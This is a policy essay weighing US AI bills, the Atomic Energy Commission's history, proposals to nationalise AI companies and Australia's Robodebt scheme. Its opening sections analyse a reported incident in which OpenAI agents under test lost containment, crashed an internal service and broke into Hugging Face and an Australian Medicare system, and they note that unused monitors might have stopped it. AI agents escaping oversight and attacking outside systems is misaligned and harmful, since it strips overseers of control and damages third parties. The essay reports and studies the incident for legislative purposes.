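A lot depends on when OpenAI learned that it had lost control of a model. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, so if the deadline ran from 20 July, the law would have changed little. But the agents had crashed an internal service on 4 and 5 July. If OpenAI's security team already had grounds to think it had lost control of a model, the deadline would have fallen around 8 July, three days before the attack began. The bill doesn't define loss of control, and a lawyer for the company would argue that a crash doesn't count. The bill also doesn't say whether a company "learns"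 something when one team notices it, as a team at OpenAI did in May.

Even a report on 8 July would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face, because it would have gone to the Commerce Department and nobody yet knew whom the agents would attack. Stopping the test would have required an emergency order. The definition covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, as this one was, but the damage was far below $1 billion, so the Secretary would have had to argue that worse was about to happen.

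The Kill Switch Act fits the attack badly, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing, and it covers systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test with an unreleased model. The test arguably ended once the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But an unreleased model would still have earned none of the $500 million a year that brings a company under the bill. The gap probably exists because the published text dates from 13 July, before Hugging Face had told anyone about the attack. Legislators could close it by covering internal use.

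Of the proposals, only the superintelligence ban would clearly have prohibited such a test, because it would stop advanced AI development altogether. That would sacrifice a great deal to prevent an attack that OpenAI might have stopped by switching on monitors it already had.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the Australian government that its agents had broken in. Adding that duty would impose very little burden.

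### Are the thresholds too high?

Anthropic drafted a bill that it would have to follow if it became law, and The News reports criticism that the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk, 50 people or $1 billion, is high. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the bill represents proposals it has long advocated. The same figures were already in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by Counsel Stack. This only partly answers the criticism, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

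Whether the threshold is too high depends on whether officials are suspending a whole model or restricting part of its use. The invented model from the previous section brings society $1 billion in benefits a month, so suspending it for 45 days costs $1.5 billion. That is more than the cost of the smallest disaster that could justify the suspension. Fifty deaths come to about $650 million at the US transport department's figure of $13 million per life. A much lower threshold for suspending a whole model would let officials cause more harm than they prevent. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary restrict one use or one group of users, which costs far less and could reasonably have a lower threshold.

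The threshold for reporting an incident should not be high. A report takes a few hours of work, and officials need to know about small incidents to recognise when a large one is coming.

The word "imminent" may be a bigger problem than the numbers. A model that steadily helps a group towards a biological weapon over two years might not present an imminent threat until it was too late to act. In his June essay, Amodei compared his plan to the power to ground an aircraft that fails safety tests, but the draft, as reported, sets a condition that is harder to meet than failing a test.

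Anthropic's interest shows most clearly in another clause, which would bar every other department and official from suspending a model. In June the government had used export-control law to force two of Anthropic's models offline, and this clause would prevent a repeat. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower version that applies to any action taken on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, even by the president. A decent argument for such a rule, whoever proposes it, is that careful limits on a power achieve little if officials can avoid them by using another law.

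### Why computing thresholds go out of date

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later training as well as the first run, but not the computing a model uses when it works longer on a question, so the definition deals with only part of the problem that OpenAI's o1 exposed in 2024.

Developers also need less computing each year for the same result. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing required for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. David Sacks's figures imply that leading models now use about 10²⁷ operations, or ten times the threshold. If the trend continues:

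- A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10.
- 3.3 halvings × 8 months is about 27 months.

In a little over two years, a company could therefore build a model as capable as today's best without being covered by the law. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the threshold every two years but allows only an increase. This protects small developers from an agency that keeps expanding its reach, but officials could not lower the threshold if dangerous models became cheap to build.

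Defenders of such thresholds reply that a developer knows before training starts how much computing it will use, whereas nobody can measure a model's danger in advance. They add that frontier companies will keep using more computing, so the law would still cover the most capable models. Both points are sound, but a model that can help build a weapon is still dangerous when better models exist. A sensible compromise would let officials lower the threshold after publishing evidence that smaller models had reached a specific dangerous capability.

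### Fifty state laws or one

Preemption means a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Trahan praising the bill's "single, clear national standard".

The current patchwork of state laws is smaller than the phrase "fifty states" suggests. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) gives the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the bill would displace, and these three are very similar. Under the bill, states would keep their laws on children's safety, consumer protection and how businesses use AI. Complying with three similar disclosure laws cannot be very expensive for a company with billions in revenue.

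But a strong federal law can be better than several weak state ones. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, which the three laws it would have replaced probably did not.

The bill's timing is harder to defend. As introduced, it would displace state rules as soon as it became law, but give large developers a year to publish a federal safety framework and the government 180 days to set up incident reporting. For part of that time, developers might have no enforceable duty under either system. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements were ready.

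An earlier draft by the same sponsors would have preempted state laws for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed that draft. Trahan's November revision would instead set minimum federal rules and keep any state law that protects people more. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's Democratic sponsor, also opposes federal rules that would prevent states from going further.

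A federal floor lets states make up for a weak federal law, and Congress can draw on California's experience when it revises that law. But companies would lose much of what they wanted from preemption, so they have less reason to support the bill. Congress could compromise by setting one federal format and deadline for incident reports while letting states require stricter safeguards.

### Competition with China

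Disclosure and incident reporting barely slow a developer down, so the common objection that American rules will let China take the lead is a weak argument against requiring them. China's own rules also weaken the objection, because Chinese companies already need clearance before they launch a service to the public.

A release review is more burdensome, because a developer waiting up to 60 days for the NSA would lose sales and customer feedback. It could still continue its research, including training its next model.

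The objection is strongest against a pause on development. If American companies stop and Chinese ones do not, any American lead shrinks by roughly the length of the pause. The Sanders and Casar bill sets no end date for its pause, whose length depends on how quickly a new department can hire staff and write rules. Its sponsors would pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. They also think that winning a race to build something uncontrollable would be no victory. That is right if the machine would be uncontrollable, so they and their opponents disagree more about whether AI can be controlled than about China.

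### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question the idea of stopping models. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and institutions adapt slowly. They expect the same of AI, which would leave more time to respond to its dangers than people who fear a sudden leap to superintelligence expect.

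They argue that restrictions on who may build powerful models will become harder to enforce as the cost of building them falls, and would also concentrate AI in a few companies, whose mistakes would then affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and repairing harm, for example by securing software, collecting incident reports and keeping AI available to defenders.

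The Hugging Face attack supports them in some ways. The victim detected the intruders itself, repaired the damage and analysed the attack with a freely downloadable Chinese model, which a strict licensing system might have kept from it. But the Medicare breach weakens the case for resilience, because Services Australia did not notice the break-in.

Resilience also works better against damage that can be repaired, such as a hacked server that a company restores from a backup, than against an engineered virus that kills people. And a downloadable model can spread quickly, before institutions have adapted. The case for a power to stop models therefore rests mainly on harms that are fast and irreversible.

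Legislators can adopt most of what these bills contain without choosing between the two approaches. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and requiring developers to report an escape helps potential victims prepare.

### Would a ban give governments too much power?

The superintelligence ban relies on a vague definition. The sponsors' summary covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a broader version, which includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say existing models already come close to that.

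An official who could apply such a definition would have enormous influence over AI companies, because the penalties are 20 years in prison for individuals and dissolution of the company, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department could use the threat of these penalties to frighten a developer into doing something unrelated to safety, without ever bringing a case. Precise technical tests and quick access to a court would reduce this danger, and the sponsors want expert scientists to advise the department.

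A ban might also leave the government as the only developer of superintelligence. The sponsors' summary says that no "person or entity" may develop it. American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, so whether the ban covered the government would depend largely on how the law defined "entity". The FRONTIER Act excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. Anyone who fears that AI could help a government dominate its citizens should want these laws to bind the army and the intelligence agencies too.

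Supporters of the ban, some of whom work at AI companies, see the greater danger in leaving the decision to those companies. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, Swante Scholz, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. If he is right, an overbearing department would be worth accepting, but if the chance of catastrophe is tiny, the same department would seriously threaten liberty for little benefit. A lesser power, such as an order that expires after 45 days unless a judge extends it, would be reasonable over a much wider range of estimates of that chance.

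### What Congress could pass

None of the four bills introduced by the end of November 2026 had passed either chamber. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows that bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

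Congress would be more receptive to them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lieu joins the House leadership, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The News reports that the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, has also worked with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks.

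The Democrats would still need at least four Republican senators, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could then veto the bill. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes his promise to the United Nations in September: "We will only encourage superintelligence." Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if no Democrat defected, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The superintelligence ban has almost no chance of getting those votes, but a law on incident reporting might get them, especially if the White House decides to give its voluntary accord legal force.

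## Nuclear energy under the Atomic Energy Commission, and proposals to nationalise AI companies

None of the bills before Congress would nationalise an AI developer. People who favour nationalisation often cite nuclear energy, which the US government ran as a monopoly after the Second World War.

### The monopoly of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. In January 1947 the AEC took over the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The Act gave the government ownership of practically all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and the plants that produced it, and banned patents on nuclear weapons.

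Contractors still did most of the work. The AEC inherited about 4,000 government workers and about 38,000 contractor employees. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and General Electric ran the plutonium factory at Hanford in Washington State.

The law treated information about making weapons or fissile material as secret from the moment it existed, unless the AEC decided to release it. Someone who passed it to another country could face the death penalty. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while the army was in charge, and the Soviets tested a copy in August 1949.

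In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors if the AEC licensed them. The AEC now had to both promote nuclear power and decide whether each reactor was safe. It helped pay for early plants, and it owned their fuel until the law changed in 1964. In 1957 Congress limited the total compensation for a nuclear accident to $560 million, most of which would come from the government. This made investors more willing to build reactors but gave them less reason to worry about a large accident.

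The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers said there was too little evidence that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit could run safely. The AEC allowed construction anyway and at first kept the advice from the public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, though little radiation escaped.

### What the monopoly achieved

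No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

State control probably contributed to both results, since a company that could sell bombs would have found buyers. But treaties, American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of making fissile material also discouraged countries from building weapons. The AEC sometimes made it easier to build them. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, it supplied heavy water for a research reactor in India, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

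### Fallout, human experiments and accidents

Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada. Wind carried radioactive iodine across the country, and children drank it in milk. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that this exposure would cause about 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer (plausible range 11,000 to 212,000). Most people survive thyroid cancer. After fallout spoiled photographic film, the AEC began giving Kodak and other film manufacturers advance information about fallout, but it did not give dairy farmers the same information.

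People who lived downwind sued the government. A federal judge found it negligent in 1984, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 1987 because the law protects the government from many lawsuits over policy choices. Congress created a compensation fund in 1990. The state had harmed its own citizens and the courts could not make it pay, contrary to the usual externalities argument that a state will count harms a company ignores.

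The AEC also paid for experiments on people. In 1995 a presidential advisory committee reported that the federal government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, though other agencies ran many of them. Doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, most of whom did not know what they were being given. The last of these injections took place after the AEC took over. At a Massachusetts school for boys with learning disabilities, researchers partly funded by the AEC fed pupils cereal containing radioactive tracers. Most of the experiments used doses too small to cause much physical harm. But the committee found that officials had kept some of them secret to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment rather than to protect national security.

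The American stockpile grew to 31,255 nuclear warheads by 1967. The AEC built them, but presidents and Congress decided how many it should build. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In one, a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which was due partly to good engineering and, with so small a margin, partly to luck.

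Public ownership is not to blame for all of this. A private company making the same weapons for the same government would probably have had accidents too, and many of the harms followed from the decision to have a large arsenal. The concealment is more relevant to AI. Secrecy rules meant to keep bomb designs from the Soviet Union also let officials hide their own mistakes from Americans, and a state AI project would probably have similar rules.

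### Why Congress split the commission

By the early 1970s many scientists and members of Congress thought the AEC could not judge the safety of nuclear power fairly, because its job was to make nuclear power succeed. After the 1973 oil crisis, Congress also wanted a single agency to research all kinds of energy. In 1974 it split the AEC in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The weapons laboratories and research went to a separate administration and three years later to the new Department of Energy (Poneman, 2024, *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*).

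The split left the government's weapons plants mostly outside the NRC's authority. The Department of Energy still largely regulates itself, and at Hanford it is responsible for 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, some of which have leaked. No commercial American power station has left a comparable mess. A state that owned an AI developer would face the same problem of regulating itself, and would need a separate body with the power to shut down its project.

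The *FRONTIER Act* has a mild version of the problem, because the Commerce Department, which would issue its emergency orders, also promotes American industry.

### Did the NRC stifle nuclear power?

Critics of the NRC say that separating safety from promotion produced a regulator with no reason to approve anything. Utilities ordered only about a dozen reactors in the four years after it opened and cancelled all of them. No reactor ordered after the NRC opened produced power until 2023, when the first of two new reactors started up in Georgia, seven years late and far over budget. If the NRC caused this, it did a lot of harm, because the coal plants built instead of reactors killed people with their pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971.

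The timing does not fit this explanation very well. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, the year the NRC opened. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly after the oil crisis, and high interest rates hurt projects that took ten years to build. Utilities also cancelled coal plants. Safety rules had already begun to tighten under the AEC.

The NRC's later rules did raise costs, especially when it required changes to half-built plants after the Three Mile Island accident. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues found that safety rules explained part of the rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants, but that falling productivity on building sites also mattered a great deal. But the presidential commission on Three Mile Island thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

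France's nuclear programme complicates the case against state control. Its state-owned electricity company built more than 50 reactors in about two decades, using a few standard designs, and the country gets around two thirds of its electricity from them. A state-owned company can evidently build quickly when the technology is mature and the government knows what it wants, but frontier AI meets neither condition.

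The OODA Loop summary of an opinion article blames the AEC for a different failure, putting weapons before electricity that might have cost consumers almost nothing. The AEC did put weapons first, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, so even free uranium would not have brought the price close to zero.

### Who wants to nationalise AI, and why

Charles Jennings, a former technology executive, makes the comparison with the AEC directly. *To Whom Does the World Belong?* (Tanglao, 2024) quotes a *Boston Review* account, according to which President Truman placed nuclear power in a part of government "relatively insulated from day-to-day politics". That insulation was not always an advantage, given how the AEC handled fallout.

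Two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, argue for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Their reasons, as Khanna summarises them, are that AI could do as much damage as nuclear technology, that a few companies are gaining political power from it, and that the public paid for the early research and wrote the text that trained the models. The description of DBS's *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast in which the two discuss their article, also mentions a weaker option, in which the public sector would own a substantial share of the companies.

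Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*. A public fund would hold the shares and could use the income for healthcare, housing or direct payments to Americans. The government would also get voting rights, board seats and the power to block decisions.

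Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who writes about national security, wants the government to take full ownership of the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) points out that some of the companies' own researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10 percent, while sceptics suspect that such forecasts are meant to impress investors. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but he thinks the owners are unfit to keep the technology either way. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he opposes bailing out the owners and suggests giving them $20 and bus fare.

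Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, make a different case for nationalisation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026). They argue that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because their models are expensive to train, lose their lead within months and face free competitors from China and elsewhere. If investors give up on them, Schneier and Sanders would divide the companies in two. Public laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers, much as they supply water. The laboratories would take no money from advertisers and train only on properly licensed data.

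Schneier had earlier proposed a milder policy in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*. The federal government would fund models that compete with private ones, like a public option in health insurance. This would cost less and leave the companies alone, but it would not stop a private developer from releasing a dangerous model.

Even some of the people who would lose their companies see the appeal. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.)

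The argument for nationalising AI companies because their models are dangerous is strongest if the companies succeed and those models become very powerful. But Schneier and Sanders's plan would take effect only if the companies fail financially, so it offers little protection against a developer that is both dangerous and profitable.

### What the state would have to pay

Ackerman's price is too low to satisfy the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, usually interpreted by courts as the market price. Investors have talked of valuing OpenAI and Anthropic at about $1 trillion each. Schneier and Sanders say Congress oversees $200 billion of research and development. If that is a yearly figure, buying one company for $1 trillion would cost as much as five years of that research and development.

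Waiting for a collapse would make the purchase much cheaper. But the new owner would still need to train replacements for models that go out of date within months, and Schneier and Sanders themselves say that customers may never cover that expense. They can fairly reply that the public pays for many useful things that make no profit. Congress would then have to provide the money every year, even in years when voters disliked AI.

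Senator Sanders's plan would avoid the purchase price by using a tax, if the courts accept it as a tax. But it would recreate the AEC's conflict of interest. If a safety rule reduced the companies' value by $100 billion, the public fund would lose about $50 billion.

### Objections to public ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that even a partial state stake would require officials to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set airline fares and routes, as a warning about regulatory capture. According to the R Street Institute, the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board, decided that abolishing it was the only way to help passengers.

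The Civil Aeronautics Board is a good example of what goes wrong when officials run a market. But Congress abolished the board and retained the Federal Aviation Administration, and flying kept getting safer. The history therefore counts against state control of the market but not against safety rules.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) adds that politicians treated Facebook's dominance as permanent until teenagers lost interest in it. If a government bought today's leading AI companies, other companies might be leading five years later.

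In his reply to Senator Sanders, reported by Asianet Newsable, David Sacks predicts that a government AI would "curate reality" and become a tool for surveillance and censorship. But President Trump, for whom Sacks worked, had hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes, as Ma (2026) notes in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

The left is also divided over nationalisation. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict huge job losses can hardly call it unfair if the public takes a share of their companies. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that companies designed AI to make labour cheap and to concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this. That reply is too pessimistic if the owner can decide what the technology is for, as Schneier and Sanders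 hope. But a government short of money might want cheap labour as much as a company does.

### Uranium and software

The nuclear analogy holds only if AI shares the features that made state control of nuclear technology possible. Khanna thinks it mostly doesn't, because governments can fence off reactors and check for missing uranium, while AI consists of code and knowledge that have already spread to millions of laptops.

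Spies at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union the bomb's design by 1945, but the Soviets needed four more years to produce the plutonium and build a weapon. Someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that weighs less than a phone.

Training a new frontier model is much more like producing plutonium, because it needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and buildings that satellites can see. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers agree to control, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. By that measure, AI would be easier to control than nuclear technology. But Belfield assumes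 that better AI will keep needing more computing, and says his proposals would make much less sense if developers found methods that needed less of it.

A state could plausibly control who trains the next frontier model by licensing data centres or restricting chip sales, without owning the developer.

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Watson argues in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed* that the agency is a poor example to follow. Its inspectors did miss Iraq's weapons programme before 1991, and North Korea expelled them and built a bomb. But they have also monitored hundreds of facilities for decades. Inspecting AI would be much harder, because inspectors would have to look for copies of a computer file.

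### Staff who can leave

A government can seize a building full of chips, but it can't make researchers work hard, or at all. A former technical employee of a frontier developer explores this problem in a thought experiment. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, imagines the government slowly taking control of an unwilling company:

1. The government obtains a current model, which is out of date within months.
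2. It then forces the company to train a version without certain safeguards. Staff obey slowly, and a few of the most important researchers leave.
3. Investors take fright, and the government has to guarantee the company's debts in return for seats on the board.
4. Secret work and paperwork slow everyone down, more people leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

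The story is invented, as jhallard says, and a company whose staff wanted public ownership might fare better. But the basic worry is reasonable, because much of what researchers know is not written down, and the best researchers are rich enough to quit.

Schneier and Sanders would make this harder by bringing pay into line with the civil service, and they say anyone who dislikes that can work elsewhere. Most federal salaries are capped at about $200,000 a year. According to jhallard, Meta has offered top researchers tens of millions, so some would give up 99 percent of their pay. Manhattan Project scientists accepted modest salaries, but they were fighting Nazi Germany and no rival employer was offering to make them rich.

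The government could get round the pay limit by using contractors, as the AEC did. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, notes that the Energy Department still does this at its Oak Ridge laboratory, which is run by a private organisation called UT-Battelle. A contractor can pay more than the civil service, but much of the expertise stays outside the government, and officials must supervise people who know more than they do, a difficulty the FAA had with Boeing.

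The difficulty may shrink because AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and a company that depended on 15 executives instead of 200 researchers would be easier to control. jhallard therefore thinks a patient government might eventually succeed where a hasty one would fail. That should also worry anyone counting on the staff to resist a government with bad intentions.

### What governments want from powerful technology

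Some opponents of government control argue that officials would oversee AI badly because their own incentives are dangerous. Most victims of a global catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born, who can't vote in the next election, whereas a military advantage over a rival brings immediate benefits. They note that governments strictly regulated civilian nuclear power while racing one another to build enough weapons to destroy civilisation.

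The history of the hydrogen bomb supports them. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build one, and three of the five commissioners agreed. President Truman ordered the bomb anyway in January 1950, because he expected the Soviet Union to build its own. In 1954 the AEC took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Truman may have been right about the Soviets, who had a hydrogen bomb by 1955. But a state AI project would be under the same pressure from rivals, and its safety researchers could lose their jobs in the same way.

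This is a better argument against state ownership than against regulation. A government can restrict private developers or build military AI without doing the other. Private ownership doesn't keep AI away from armies, since developers sell to them. Ackerman mainly objects that AI is becoming part of the security services, yet nationalisation would hand the whole industry to the government that runs them.

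### One project or several?

The best safety argument for a single national project is that it would end the race between American companies. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster over some period.

- Five developers: 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 percent.
- One developer: 2 percent.

The single project is safer unless nationalisation makes it nearly five times as dangerous as each company was. If two foreign developers with the same risk continue, the total risk falls only from 13.2 to 5.9 percent. Even that benefit could disappear if their governments responded to an American state project by starting their own and cutting back on safety, as the Soviet Union and the United States did with reactors and weapons.

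The numbers also don't cover what happens if nothing goes wrong. Whoever ran the only project would have extraordinary power, with no rival to notice its mistakes. The AEC itself did not fully trust a monopoly, and in 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, partly to give Los Alamos competition.

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies run a joint project, to reduce the danger of a single powerful owner. More governments could then object to misuse, but they could also delay every decision, and China would still be outside the project.

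The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed keeping developers private and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Under this model, which he calls open global investment, a dangerous plan would normally need the consent of both the company and the government of the country where it is based, whereas a state project needs only the government's. Existing owners would also resist it less than nationalisation, because nobody would seize their property. But the government's consent would matter little where the law gives it no power to stop a model. Small shareholders rarely control a company's managers, and poor countries could not afford many shares.

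Many people expect government control to develop less neatly than any of these plans propose. *Soft Nationalization* argues that a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic, because AI already has tens of thousands of workers and more than $1 trillion of private money, and that the government will take control gradually. Kalash thinks this has begun, through state shareholdings, subsidies and government contracts in several countries. Such control can grow without any public decision about who is responsible for safety.

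### How often has the government controlled a new technology?

The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important technologies from 1880 to 2023, including the car, the computer and the first synthetic virus. The list can be used to estimate roughly how unusual state control of advanced AI would be. The US government counts as controlling a technology if it could make at least half the important decisions about developing and using it, alone or with partners. Some inventions count as fractions because several groups developed them separately.

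| Technologies | Number | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| High cost (over $1 billion at today's scale) | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Lower cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Frontier AI is expensive and governments treat it as a matter of national rivalry, so the higher figures may be better guides than the average. But the sample is so small that, even if it were a random selection of important technologies, the true share could easily be anywhere from 11 to 45 percent, and the gap between wartime and peacetime could be due to chance. The list also leaves out well-known inventions such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR and is inconsistent about which moment counts as the invention.

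The estimate is about who controlled a technology when it first worked. AI companies already exist and have customers and shareholders, so the government would have to take over an industry instead of starting one, and most of the listed cases provide little evidence about that. A base rate also cannot show whether government control was a good idea, because it counts well-run and disastrous projects the same way.

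## Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the stolen NSA exploit

Governments have also done harm with software. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands used it to pick out benefit recipients, then pursued hundreds of thousands of them for money that many did not owe. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost a hacking tool, and someone else used it in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. These cases resemble AI more than the atomic bomb does, and opponents of government control can fairly cite all three.

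### How Robodebt created false debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Software compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Officials had made such comparisons for years, but they had examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year by hand and asked employers for details if necessary. The government wanted Robodebt to process 866,857 cases with as little human involvement as possible, according to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023)). People who could not explain a mismatch got a debt automatically.

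The employers' figures often covered a whole year, but Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight. The software therefore divided the total evenly between the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

To see how this creates a false debt, suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$200 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. (These figures are invented.) A casual worker earns A$1,560 in each of 10 fortnights and nothing in the other 16. She claims the benefit only when she has no work, and is entitled to the full A$600 each time. The software would calculate:

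- Income for the year: 10 × A$1,560 = A$15,600.
- Average income: A$15,600 ÷ 26 = A$600 a fortnight.
- Benefit due at that income: A$600 − 0.5 × (A$600 − A$200) = A$400.
- Supposed overpayment: 16 × (A$600 − A$400) = A$3,200.
- Debt with the scheme's 10 percent penalty: A$3,520.

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing. She could prove this with old payslips, but the scheme went back about five years, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

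### The warnings

Officials had many chances to stop the scheme:

- In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the way of calculating benefits would not change.
- By January 2017, newspapers were full of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The system had by then used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had processed online.
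- In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the debts were accurate. Officials had contributed a good deal to his report, and ministers used it to answer critics.
- A tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.
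- In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finished the draft or acted on it.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after two recipients went to court and its most senior legal adviser told it that averaging could not prove a debt. It then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, and reports that some recipients went without food or took their own lives.

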